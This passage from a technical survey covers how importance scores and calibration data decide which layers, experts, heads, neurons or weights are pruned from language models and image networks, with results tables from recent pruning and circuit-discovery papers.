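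*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to choose which whole layers to remove from language models. In one test, removing layers 27, 10 and 11 separately gave perplexities of 14.98, 14.99 and 15.02, so layers 27 and 10 looked like the best pair to remove. But removing that pair gave 15.45, while removing layers 10 and 11 gave 15.43. Testing the layers again after removing layer 27 also led to the slightly worse pair. The two layers that matter least individually are therefore not always the best pair to remove, though the difference in perplexity here was only 0.02.

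Calculating exact Shapley values for a model with 32 layers would require running every possible subset of layers, about 4.3 billion. Ding and colleagues instead ran 8,000 random subsets on ten short texts and trained a tiny network to predict the perplexity of other subsets. They then estimated the Shapley values from its predictions for 80,000 subsets. The process took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Their paper gives two different figures for how long the same estimate would take without the predictor, 160 hours and 320 hours.

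The predictor is reliable only for subsets like those it was trained on. It explained about 94% of the variation when the test subsets kept 18 to 30 layers, as the training subsets did, but only 25% when many of them kept 12 to 16.

The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2 after pruning. ShortGPT scores each layer once, while SLEB removes one layer at a time and rescores the remaining layers after each removal.

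| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SLEB | Shapley estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 158.0 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

SLEB achieves most of the same improvement over ShortGPT. Shapley values have their largest advantage over SLEB with 12 layers removed, but that result depends on the settings. When Ding and colleagues varied the number of random subsets between 3,000 and 15,000, the perplexity ranged from 38.1 to 54.6, and the setting used in the table gave the lowest value. With 100 calibration texts instead of ten, the perplexity was 61.9, worse than SLEB's result with ten. In Llama-3-8B, removing 12 layers by Shapley value gave a perplexity of 304.5 on the same text, compared with 126.9 for SLEB, although the Shapley method did better on two other text collections.

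## The choice of data, target and unit size

Magnitude and a few other scores use only the weights. Every other score depends on the calibration data and on what the researcher measures, as does the result of an exact ablation.

Suppose removing component A raises the loss by 2 on tax questions and has no effect on other inputs, while removing component B raises the loss by 0.02 on every input.

| Share of tax questions in the data | Score of A | Score of B |
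|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| None | 0 | 0.02 |

If 2% of real questions are about tax, A matters twice as much as B on average, but an engineer whose calibration data has few or no tax questions would remove A first. A random sample of 128 real inputs would contain no tax questions about 8% of the time. A larger random sample would make this less likely, but adding more text from a source that never mentions tax would not help. If only 0.5% of real questions are about tax, the middle row is accurate, but removing A would still raise the loss by 2 on every tax question.

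### Experts missing from the calibration data

This problem is easy to see in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each block of neurons with many smaller blocks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so an expert may do almost nothing on one kind of input and a lot on another.

Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed half the experts from Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text. Each expert's score measured how much its layer's output changes when that expert is missing. The 1,000 calibration examples were mostly conversations about ordinary photographs, and pruning lowered the model's score on questions about charts from 85.3% to 69.6%. When Kim replaced 300 of the examples with charts, the pruned model scored 83.5%. Its scores on three other image tests stayed about the same or improved.

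The number of examples mattered much less than their content. Using as few as 100 of the original examples lowered the chart score by at most 3.5 points. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) also found that, beyond a small number of examples, more calibration data did not consistently help.

In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) pruned half the experts from three language models, using either general text or GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, to choose which to remove. Switching from general text to GSM8K changed 30 to 35% of the experts chosen for removal, while switching to a new sample of general text changed 4 to 6%. They suggest this is because mathematics uses fewer experts, so the score marks the idle ones for removal.

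In one version of the experiment, the router sent the removed experts' work to the remaining ones, so the calibration text affected only which experts were removed. OLMoE, one of the three models, then solved 0.7% of new GSM8K problems after calibration on general text and 44.3% after calibration on GSM8K. The intact model solved 45.5%. Calibrating on mathematics raised OLMoE's average on nine multiple-choice tests from 51.5% to 54.0%, but another of the models did worse on these tests.

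### Web text, code and mathematics

Calibration data also affects the pruning of individual weights in ordinary language models. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 text passages for calibration. The table shows the pruned model's scores as percentages of the intact model's. The mixed data was equal parts general text, common-sense questions, code and mathematics.

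| Method | Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | Web pages (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| SparseGPT | Mathematics (MetaMath) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| SparseGPT | Mixed | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Wanda | Web pages (C4) | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Wanda | Mathematics (MetaMath) | 35.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| Wanda | Mixed | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
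| Magnitude | None | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

With SparseGPT, the common-sense scores were nearly the same for all three kinds of data, but the model calibrated on web pages lost almost all its ability to write code. The mixed data also did better than web pages on tests unrelated to the calibration data, averaging 64.4% against 44.4%. The choice of data mattered less when fewer weights were removed. The gap between mixed data and web pages in the average of the four columns was 4.6 points with 30% of weights removed, compared with 18.8 points at 60%.

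Only part of this effect comes from ranking the weights differently. SparseGPT also uses the calibration data to adjust the surviving weights, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this makes it more sensitive to the data. Wanda doesn't adjust the weights, and switching it from web pages to mixed data raised its code score from 1.3% to 14.7%, a much smaller gain than with SparseGPT. Magnitude uses no calibration data, so unrepresentative data can't affect it, but it did worse than Wanda did with any of these datasets.

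The choice of calibration data makes little difference in some experiments. In *GRASPrune* (2026), average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests ranged only from 59.4% to 62.1% across data from Wikipedia, newspapers and web pages. But all three sources are general English text, and the tests did not include writing code or solving mathematics problems. *REAP the Experts* (2025) shows why the choice of test matters. Models calibrated on web pages did slightly better on multiple-choice questions than those calibrated on code, but most of the web-calibrated models could no longer write coherent code.

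First-order Taylor scores can be especially sensitive to the choice of calibration data, because the data determines the gradient as well as the activations. In *Think Before You Prune*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) removed heads and neurons from Qwen3-8B, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The intact model solved 96.7% of GSM8K problems. When they removed 30% using web pages for calibration, the model solved fewer than 10% with every method they tried. The next table shows the results when they calibrated on GSM8K problems with either human-written solutions or the model's own reasoning.

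| Share removed | Wanda, human solutions | First-order, human solutions | First-order, model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.9% | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 16.4% | 79.7% | 92.7% |
| 40% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 65.1% |

The model's own reasoning is closer to the text it produces in use. However, the scores in the last column also left out the loss on the question, which may account for some of the improvement. Pruning changes how the model reasons, so the calibration text goes out of date. When the partly pruned model wrote new reasoning at each stage, accuracy at 40% rose to 81.3%. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, also improved SparseGPT by adding the model's own reasoning to the calibration data.

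### Choosing parts by choosing examples

Researchers can use this dependence on data to find the parts behind a particular behaviour. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) used the same scoring method for three purposes by changing the reference examples. They used general web text to choose weights to remove for compression, sentences from the name task to find a circuit, and prompts that led to toxic answers to find neurons involved in toxicity.

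Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a neuron's sum and the neuron has a score of 8, the inputs receive 6 and 2. Each component's final score is its average over the reference examples.

To remove an unwanted behaviour with little other damage, they ranked components by

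score on general text − score on unwanted behaviour

and removed the lowest. A neuron with scores of 0.1 on general text and 0.9 on toxic examples gets −0.8, so it goes before a neuron that scores 0.9 on both. In OPT, a language model with 125 million weights, they used 93 prompts that had produced very toxic answers and 128 passages of web text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers they pruned, lowered the average toxicity of the answers without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. In a similar experiment, removing about 7,000 weights made the model repeat itself less.

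Hatefi and colleagues measured these improvements on the same prompts they used to choose the components, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller. They also warn that the reference examples must isolate the unwanted behaviour from the model's general abilities. If every toxic example insulted someone's cooking, for instance, the scores might pick out neurons that handle food.

More data did help this method. When it removed half of TinyLlama's roughly one billion weights, perplexity was 11.85 with 128 reference texts and 11.35 with 8,192. Wanda reached 11.52 with only 128 texts.

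### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

The researcher must also decide which tokens to measure the loss on. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that measuring it on the final answer to a mathematics problem can be a serious mistake, though this seems the natural choice because only the answer counts as right or wrong.

Mishra tested four models that reason step by step. Two were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, trained on a larger model's reasoning, and two were Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. Each pair had one model with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. Mishra scored each attention head by how much mean ablation raised the loss on the chosen tokens. Each run used 128 GSM8K problems that the model had answered correctly, together with its reasoning, as calibration data.

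When the reasoning was present, the loss on the answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so the models typically gave each answer token a probability of at least 99.6%. The reasoning had already stated the answer, so the models only had to copy it. Suppose a head helps a model calculate 7 × 8. If the text already contains "7 × 8 = 56", removing the head may have no effect on the final "56". But when the pruned model has to write its own reasoning, it may get the multiplication wrong. Here, the choice of tokens causes the saturation.

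Mishra then pruned heads by their scores on either the answer or the reasoning and compared accuracy on at least 500 new problems. Mishra removed enough heads that pruning by reasoning scores roughly halved the model's accuracy.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy lost by scoring the answer instead of the reasoning | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
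| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

The loss was large in both smaller models and occurred in every run. The results for the larger models are inconclusive. In the larger DeepSeek model, scoring the answer did worse than scoring the reasoning in one run and better in the other two.

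These head scores came from real ablation, which measured the wrong effect, so a better approximation of the removal effect would not have prevented the damage.

However, saturation may not be the whole explanation. Mishra also scored the answer with the reasoning deleted from the text, which raised the loss to about 1.2 to 1.7. This target was no longer saturated, but pruning by it did just as badly in the smaller models, with gaps of 27.6 and 35.9 points. The experiment therefore supports scoring the reasoning, but it does not show that the nearly zero loss caused the bad choices.

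Mishra expected the damage to be greatest where one head dominated the answer scores. A single head accounted for at least 97% of the total score in the DeepSeek models, compared with 26% and 60% in the Qwen models. But at both sizes, the DeepSeek model had the smaller gap. Four models, two of them with very uncertain results, are too few to settle the question. The dominant head also came first when Mishra scored the reasoning, so the answer scores ranked the most important head in the DeepSeek models correctly but the others poorly.

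Perplexity did not reliably reflect the damage, as was also the case for GPT-2's naming circuit. In the smaller DeepSeek model, pruning by answer scores raised the loss on reasoning text by 3.18 more than pruning by reasoning scores did. That made perplexity 24 times higher, which clearly showed the damage, although the paper's abstract describes perplexity as barely moving. In the larger Qwen model, pruning by answer scores gave a lower loss on reasoning text but also lower accuracy. That accuracy gap is uncertain, so more runs are needed to confirm that loss and accuracy disagree.

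Pruning by magnitude, which ignores the data, worked no better than scoring the wrong tokens. It left all four models with accuracy at or near zero. In the smaller DeepSeek model, removing the 40 heads with the smallest weights reduced accuracy from 63.0% to 1.2%.

### Importance specific to reasoning

Mishra also tried to identify heads and neurons that matter especially for reasoning, rather than for text in general, by subtracting each component's importance on comparable text without reasoning. For heads, the new ranking differed from the original about as much as it changed when recalculated on other data.

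Removing the top 1% of neurons by the subtracted score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by the original score raised it by 0.70. The original score is therefore better for choosing which neurons to protect. A neuron that handles numbers in every context may be essential for arithmetic, yet subtraction would lower its score. Hatefi and colleagues subtracted scores for a different purpose, which was to avoid removing neurons with general uses.

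### Why single neurons could not be ranked

Mishra next tested how small a component can be and still have measurable importance. The smaller DeepSeek model has 250,880 neurons. Removing one typically changed the loss on reasoning by 0.000024, while a change about the size of the computer's rounding error moved the loss by 0.0001. The measured effect of an exact ablation of a typical neuron could therefore be mostly rounding error.

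To check whether the rankings were repeatable, Mishra calculated them separately on two halves of the calibration data.

| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

For larger groups, the correlation stayed above 0.8. An attention head is also large enough to measure, because it outputs 128 numbers at each position.

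The effect of removing a group of neurons was not the sum of its members' separate effects. Mishra compared the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. All 50 sums were negative, so removing any of the groups should have improved the model, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. The group's effect was typically about a tenth as large as the sum. Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel.

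Rounding may be part of the reason. If each measurement had a small error in the same direction, the sum of 100 measurements would include all 100 errors, while removing the group requires only one measurement. Repeating the measurements with more precise arithmetic could test this. Mishra's scoring method is also unclear, because the main text describes ablation but the list of limitations mentions attribution patching.

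The limit of about 100 neurons comes from one model and one kind of task, and it describes typical neurons. Some single components, such as the super weight in Llama-7B, have effects far above any rounding error. For typical neurons, a ranking of single neurons may mostly reflect which calibration examples the researcher happened to draw.

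## How well the cheap scores do in practice, and what improves on them

Most of the failures described so far come from experiments designed to find them. In ordinary pruning, first-order scores often agree closely with the measured effect of removing each part, and retraining repairs many of the mistakes that remain.

### Agreement with exact removal in image networks

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues ranked feature maps in five combinations of network and image dataset, and compared the rankings with the measured effect of removing each map. Within a layer, the average rank correlation with that effect was 0.58 to 0.81 for the first-order score and 0.17 to 0.57 for magnitude.

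Comparing feature maps from different layers was harder. When all of VGG-16's feature maps were ranked together on the bird pictures, the first-order score had a correlation of only 0.14. Dividing each layer's scores by their norm raised it to 0.73. Even with this correction, the first-order score did worse than plain magnitude for AlexNet on ImageNet, with a correlation across layers of 0.55 compared with 0.67.

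The 2019 version of the score needs no such rescaling. Molchanov and colleagues tested it on three ImageNet networks by setting one filter at a time to zero. The table gives the rank correlation, across all layers, between each score and the measured effect of removing each filter.

| Network | Magnitude | First-order, 2016 | First-order, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.587 | 0.287 | 0.965 |
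| VGG-11 | 0.812 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.300 | 0.472 | 0.932 |

These results depend on where in the network one measures the slope. The 2019 score uses a gate just after batch normalisation. When Molchanov and colleagues moved the gate to just before batch normalisation in a smaller network, ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.924 to 0.295. This is probably because batch normalisation cancels small changes in a feature map's scale, so the slope is close to zero even if deleting the feature map would do harm. With the gate after batch normalisation, adding curvature to the score raised the correlation only from 0.924 to 0.957.

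A score can correlate highly with true importance and still badly underrate an important component. Suppose a score ranks 1,000 components in the correct order, except that it puts the most important one last. The other 999 each move by one place, and the rank correlation is 0.994. Pruning by this score would remove the most important component first.

### A test on models of atoms

Atomistic models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*, prune such models with a first-order score. To check how well the straight-line estimate holds when many components are removed together, they removed the lowest-scoring features at one point in the model MACE-MP and compared the predicted and actual changes in energy for 500 arrangements of atoms.

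| Features removed | Predicted change (meV per atom) | Actual change (meV per atom) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.95 | 2.01 | 0.997 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 14.1 | 0.972 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 46.6 | 0.876 |

The estimate was 3% too low with a quarter of the features removed and 20% too low with three quarters removed. The correlation compares arrangements of atoms, so it shows that the estimate for the whole group was larger for arrangements where the group mattered more, but not whether the score underrated any one feature. The test also measures the change in the model's output rather than in its loss, so some of the changes may have brought the energy closer to the right value.

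In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed half the channels of a larger model and retrained it briefly. Pruning by magnitude gave an average energy error of 47.7 meV per atom, worse than the 42.7 from random pruning. The first-order score gave 35.9 and the size of the activations alone gave 36.4, so including the gradient helped little.

### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

First-order scores can also find single weights that a language model depends on. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight as

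WAG = −w·g

This is the first-order Taylor estimate of the removal effect, with its sign kept, under another name. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the same product appears in earlier pruning methods. What they add is a different way to read it, as sensitivity to relative change. If a weight changes by a small fraction ε, from w to w·(1 + ε), the loss changes by about

ε·g·w

For example, increasing a weight of 2 by 1% raises the loss by 0.01 if the slope is 0.5, and so does increasing a weight of 0.02 by 1% if the slope is 50. The product g·w is the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size.

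This reading applies to small fractional changes in a weight. Removing a weight changes it by 100% (ε = −1), so it does not follow mathematically that removing the highest-scoring weights does the most harm. Datta and colleagues tested this by setting selected weights to zero in three language models and measuring performance on coding, mathematics and common-sense questions. In LLaMA3.2-3B, removing about 1,500 weights chosen by this score, or 0.5 in every million, brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. Removing the same number chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did not consistently cause collapse. With 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B answered a problem about a boy named Greg by repeating "Greg" over and over.

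The models collapsed whether the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring weights were removed. The lowest scores are negative, so removing those weights should have lowered the loss. The size of the predicted change was therefore informative, but the failure of its sign supports Molchanov and colleagues' decision to ignore the sign.

The experiment tests the weights with the highest scores, whereas pruning removes those with the lowest. It shows that some high-scoring weights are critical, but it doesn't rule out critical weights with low scores. A weight whose effect is hidden by saturation, for example, would score near zero and so would not be tested. Finding such weights would require removing low-scoring weights and measuring the damage.

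### Why ranking errors often cost little

Removing the wrong component adds only as much harm as the difference between its effect and that of the component kept in its place. If one component has a removal effect of 0.02 and another 0.01, removing the first instead of the second adds 0.01. Large networks have many components with small effects, so most swaps near the bottom of the ranking do little harm. Serious harm comes from the rare errors that rank an essential component near the bottom.

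Retraining the remaining weights recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning. In the 2016 experiments, Molchanov and colleagues pruned VGG-16 on ImageNet until it needed about a quarter of its original computation. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 77.8% of images, and further training raised this to 84.5%, compared with 89.3% for the intact network. When they pruned AlexNet with some retraining after each removal, the first-order score beat random choice by at most 4 percentage points for the same amount of computation.

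But retraining does not always make up for a bad ranking. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues pruned the first layer of each block in ResNet-20, a small image classifier with an accuracy of 92%. The table shows its accuracy after pruning and retraining. The last column shows the accuracy of a network with the same pruned shape, trained from new random weights.

| Filters chosen by | About 70% kept | About 35% kept | About 35% kept, trained from scratch |
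|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 88.2% | 71.5% | 77.9% |
| Magnitude | 86.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% |
| First-order score | 91.5% | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 91.6% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Exact removal | 91.6% | 89.7% | 88.3% |

After retraining, the first-order score did as well as exact removal, which requires far more computation. Magnitude did worse than choosing filters at random. A network with the shape that magnitude had produced reached only 62.1% even when trained from scratch (last column), so the main problem was probably that some layers had too few filters left, which retraining can't fix.

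Retraining can also make a score look better than it is. In *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues (2025) compared pruning image networks before training with pruning them after training and then retraining. With 99% of the weights removed, magnitude pruning did more than 12 percentage points better after training. They attribute its advantage over methods that prune before training to training the full network and retraining after pruning, not to the quality of the score.

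Retraining doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the original network does, because it produces a different network. It also repairs only behaviour that the retraining data covers.

### What the alternatives correct

Wanda, integrated gradients and the Hessian-vector correction each change the estimate for one component at a time. The methods in the next table account more fully for other components or replace the estimate with a measurement.

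| Method | What it can correct | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rescoring | Changes in importance caused by earlier removals | One more round of scoring after each batch of removals |
| Curvature-based scores | Zero slopes at a minimum and, with cross terms, some interactions between weights | Similar to a first-order score for the simplest versions, several times more for others |
| Learned masks | Interactions between components and the effects of large changes | A training run for the masks, with more memory |
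| Ablation of a shortlist | Any error in the estimates for the listed components | One run per component for each batch of data |

### Scoring again after each removal

A backup component may become essential once others are gone, and a first-order score can reflect this only if it is recomputed. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 of ResNet-101's 20,096 neurons at once and then retrained it, its error on ImageNet was 25.3%. When they removed 100 at a time, retraining and recomputing the scores in between, the error was 24.6%. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of new scores from that of gradual retraining. In a test on ResNet-18 without retraining, scores computed only once also did clearly worse than recomputed ones.

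Rescoring the atomistic model's features during pruning made the predicted energy change more accurate but did not improve the pruned model. Wang and colleagues removed features in steps of 6.25 percentage points, computed new scores each time and added up the estimates. With 75% removed, the estimated energy change was 45.7 meV per atom and the actual change was 46.6, an error of 2%. However, the actual change was the same when they chose all the features at once, and with 25% removed, rescoring led to a larger change, 2.58 instead of 2.01. They decided rescoring was not worth the extra computation. The experiment removed features from only one part of the model and took the same share from each type, so rescoring could not protect one layer by pruning more from another.

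### Curvature with less computation

The original objection to second-order scores was the size of the Hessian. Newer methods avoid building it by using Hessian-vector products. Sun and colleagues use a score for weight i that includes its interactions with all the other weights:

wᵢ·(hᵢ₁·w₁ + hᵢ₂·w₂ + …)

In the earlier example, two weights of 1 have curvatures of 1 and a Hessian entry of 0.9 between them, and removing both raises the loss by 1.9. Each weight gets a score of 1.9, so half the sum of the scores equals this increase. Removing only one weight raises the loss by 0.5, but half its score is 0.95. The score includes interactions with weights that stay in the network, so it can overstate the effect of removing a few.

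For whole neurons in ResNet-32, another image classifier, this score had an average rank correlation with exact removal within layers of 0.443 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The first-order score reached 0.292 and Optimal Brain Damage 0.287. On CIFAR-10 the advantage almost disappeared, at 0.421 against 0.409 for the first-order score. Sun and colleagues also pruned two ImageNet networks and retrained them:

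| Network | Speed-up | Magnitude | First-order | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 2 times | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | about 1.3 times | 77.0% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

Sun and colleagues report a much larger difference when single weights are removed. With 80% of ResNet-50's weights removed, their method kept an accuracy of 47.1%, compared with 16.1% for magnitude. With the first-order score and Optimal Brain Damage, accuracy had already fallen to about 0.1% when 10% of the weights were removed. The comparison is uneven because Sun and colleagues added magnitude to their own score, and the plain first-order score doesn't include it. They added it because some weights had gradients of zero, which made their importance hard to judge. Pruning ResNet-32 with their method took about 4.2 hours in total.

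Hutchinson's estimator estimates only the curvature for each weight, without the cross terms. It multiplies the Hessian by a random list of 1s and −1s, multiplies the result by the same list entry by entry, and averages over several lists. In the two-weight example, the list (1, 1) gives 1.9 for each weight and the list (1, −1) gives 0.1. Their average is 1, the correct curvature, because the cross terms cancel. The Fisher estimate, which averages squared gradients, is simpler.

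Gollini Navarrete and colleagues used both estimates to prune image networks before training. The computation grows with the number of weights in the same way as for a first-order score. When they removed most of the weights, w²·h with Hutchinson's estimate did best, beating the closest method without Hutchinson's estimate by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and about 3 on TinyImageNet, a larger set of images. The Fisher estimate did worse before training, when the model's probabilities are not yet accurate, but caught up after training. The first-order score beat magnitude at these pruning levels, so its failure in the experiment by Sun and colleagues does not hold for all networks.

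Pruning with the curvature scores could still cause layer collapse, but Gollini Navarrete and colleagues reduced it by briefly running data through the network before scoring the weights, to update the averages that batch normalisation uses. After this step, no layers collapsed in VGG-19 with 95% of the weights removed.

### Learning what to remove

Instead of scoring components and then cutting them, one can train a set of masks to find components that work together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, do this for the connections between components. Each connection has a mask z from 0 to 1 and passes on

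z·y + (1 − z)·y′

where y is the activation on the original prompt and y′ the activation on a second prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the masks so that the output stays close to the original while as many masks as possible go to 0. At the end, a threshold turns each mask into a decision to keep or remove the connection.

Attribution patching essentially measures the slope of the loss with respect to one mask. But training recomputes this slope as all the masks change, which lets it account for curvature in the loss and for the removal of other connections.

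Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on GPT-2 small's name task, using sentences with 30 patterns. Each circuit left out 96.6% of the model's connections. The table shows the KL divergence between each circuit's predictions and the full model's, where lower is better.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
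| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, and only Edge Pruning did better. Attribution patching had done better against ACDC in Syed and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured agreement with known circuits rather than with the model's predictions.

Edge Pruning was also the fastest method with 100,000 examples, but this matters little in comparison with attribution patching, which gained nothing from the extra examples. A researcher could run attribution patching on only 200 examples and finish in 21 seconds, while Edge Pruning took about 130 times as long on the same number.

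It also uses more memory because each component needs its own mixture of earlier activations. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections. They found a circuit of 1,041 connections that solved 79.3% of logic problems, compared with 82.0% for the full model.

Edge Pruning recovered the exact circuits in two tiny transformers built from known programs. A trained language model has no known correct circuit to check against, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model produces them. The method also rewards small circuits, which favors leaving out backup components.

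### Testing a shortlist directly

A fast score can reduce the number of exact ablations to a manageable level. ACDC's run time grows with the number of connections it tests, so starting with a tenth of GPT-2's connections would cut the run from 5.2 hours to roughly half an hour. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest a similar first step for Edge Pruning. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang patched only the neurons with the largest estimates, which took about a fiftieth of the time needed to patch every neuron.

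For pruning, the components to check are those that the score marks for removal. If there are too many to test individually, a random sample can be tested instead. If 1% of the low-scoring components are important by themselves, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only one in 100,000 is important, the chance is about 0.3%, so finding none in the sample is almost no evidence about whether the list contains a component as rare as a super weight.
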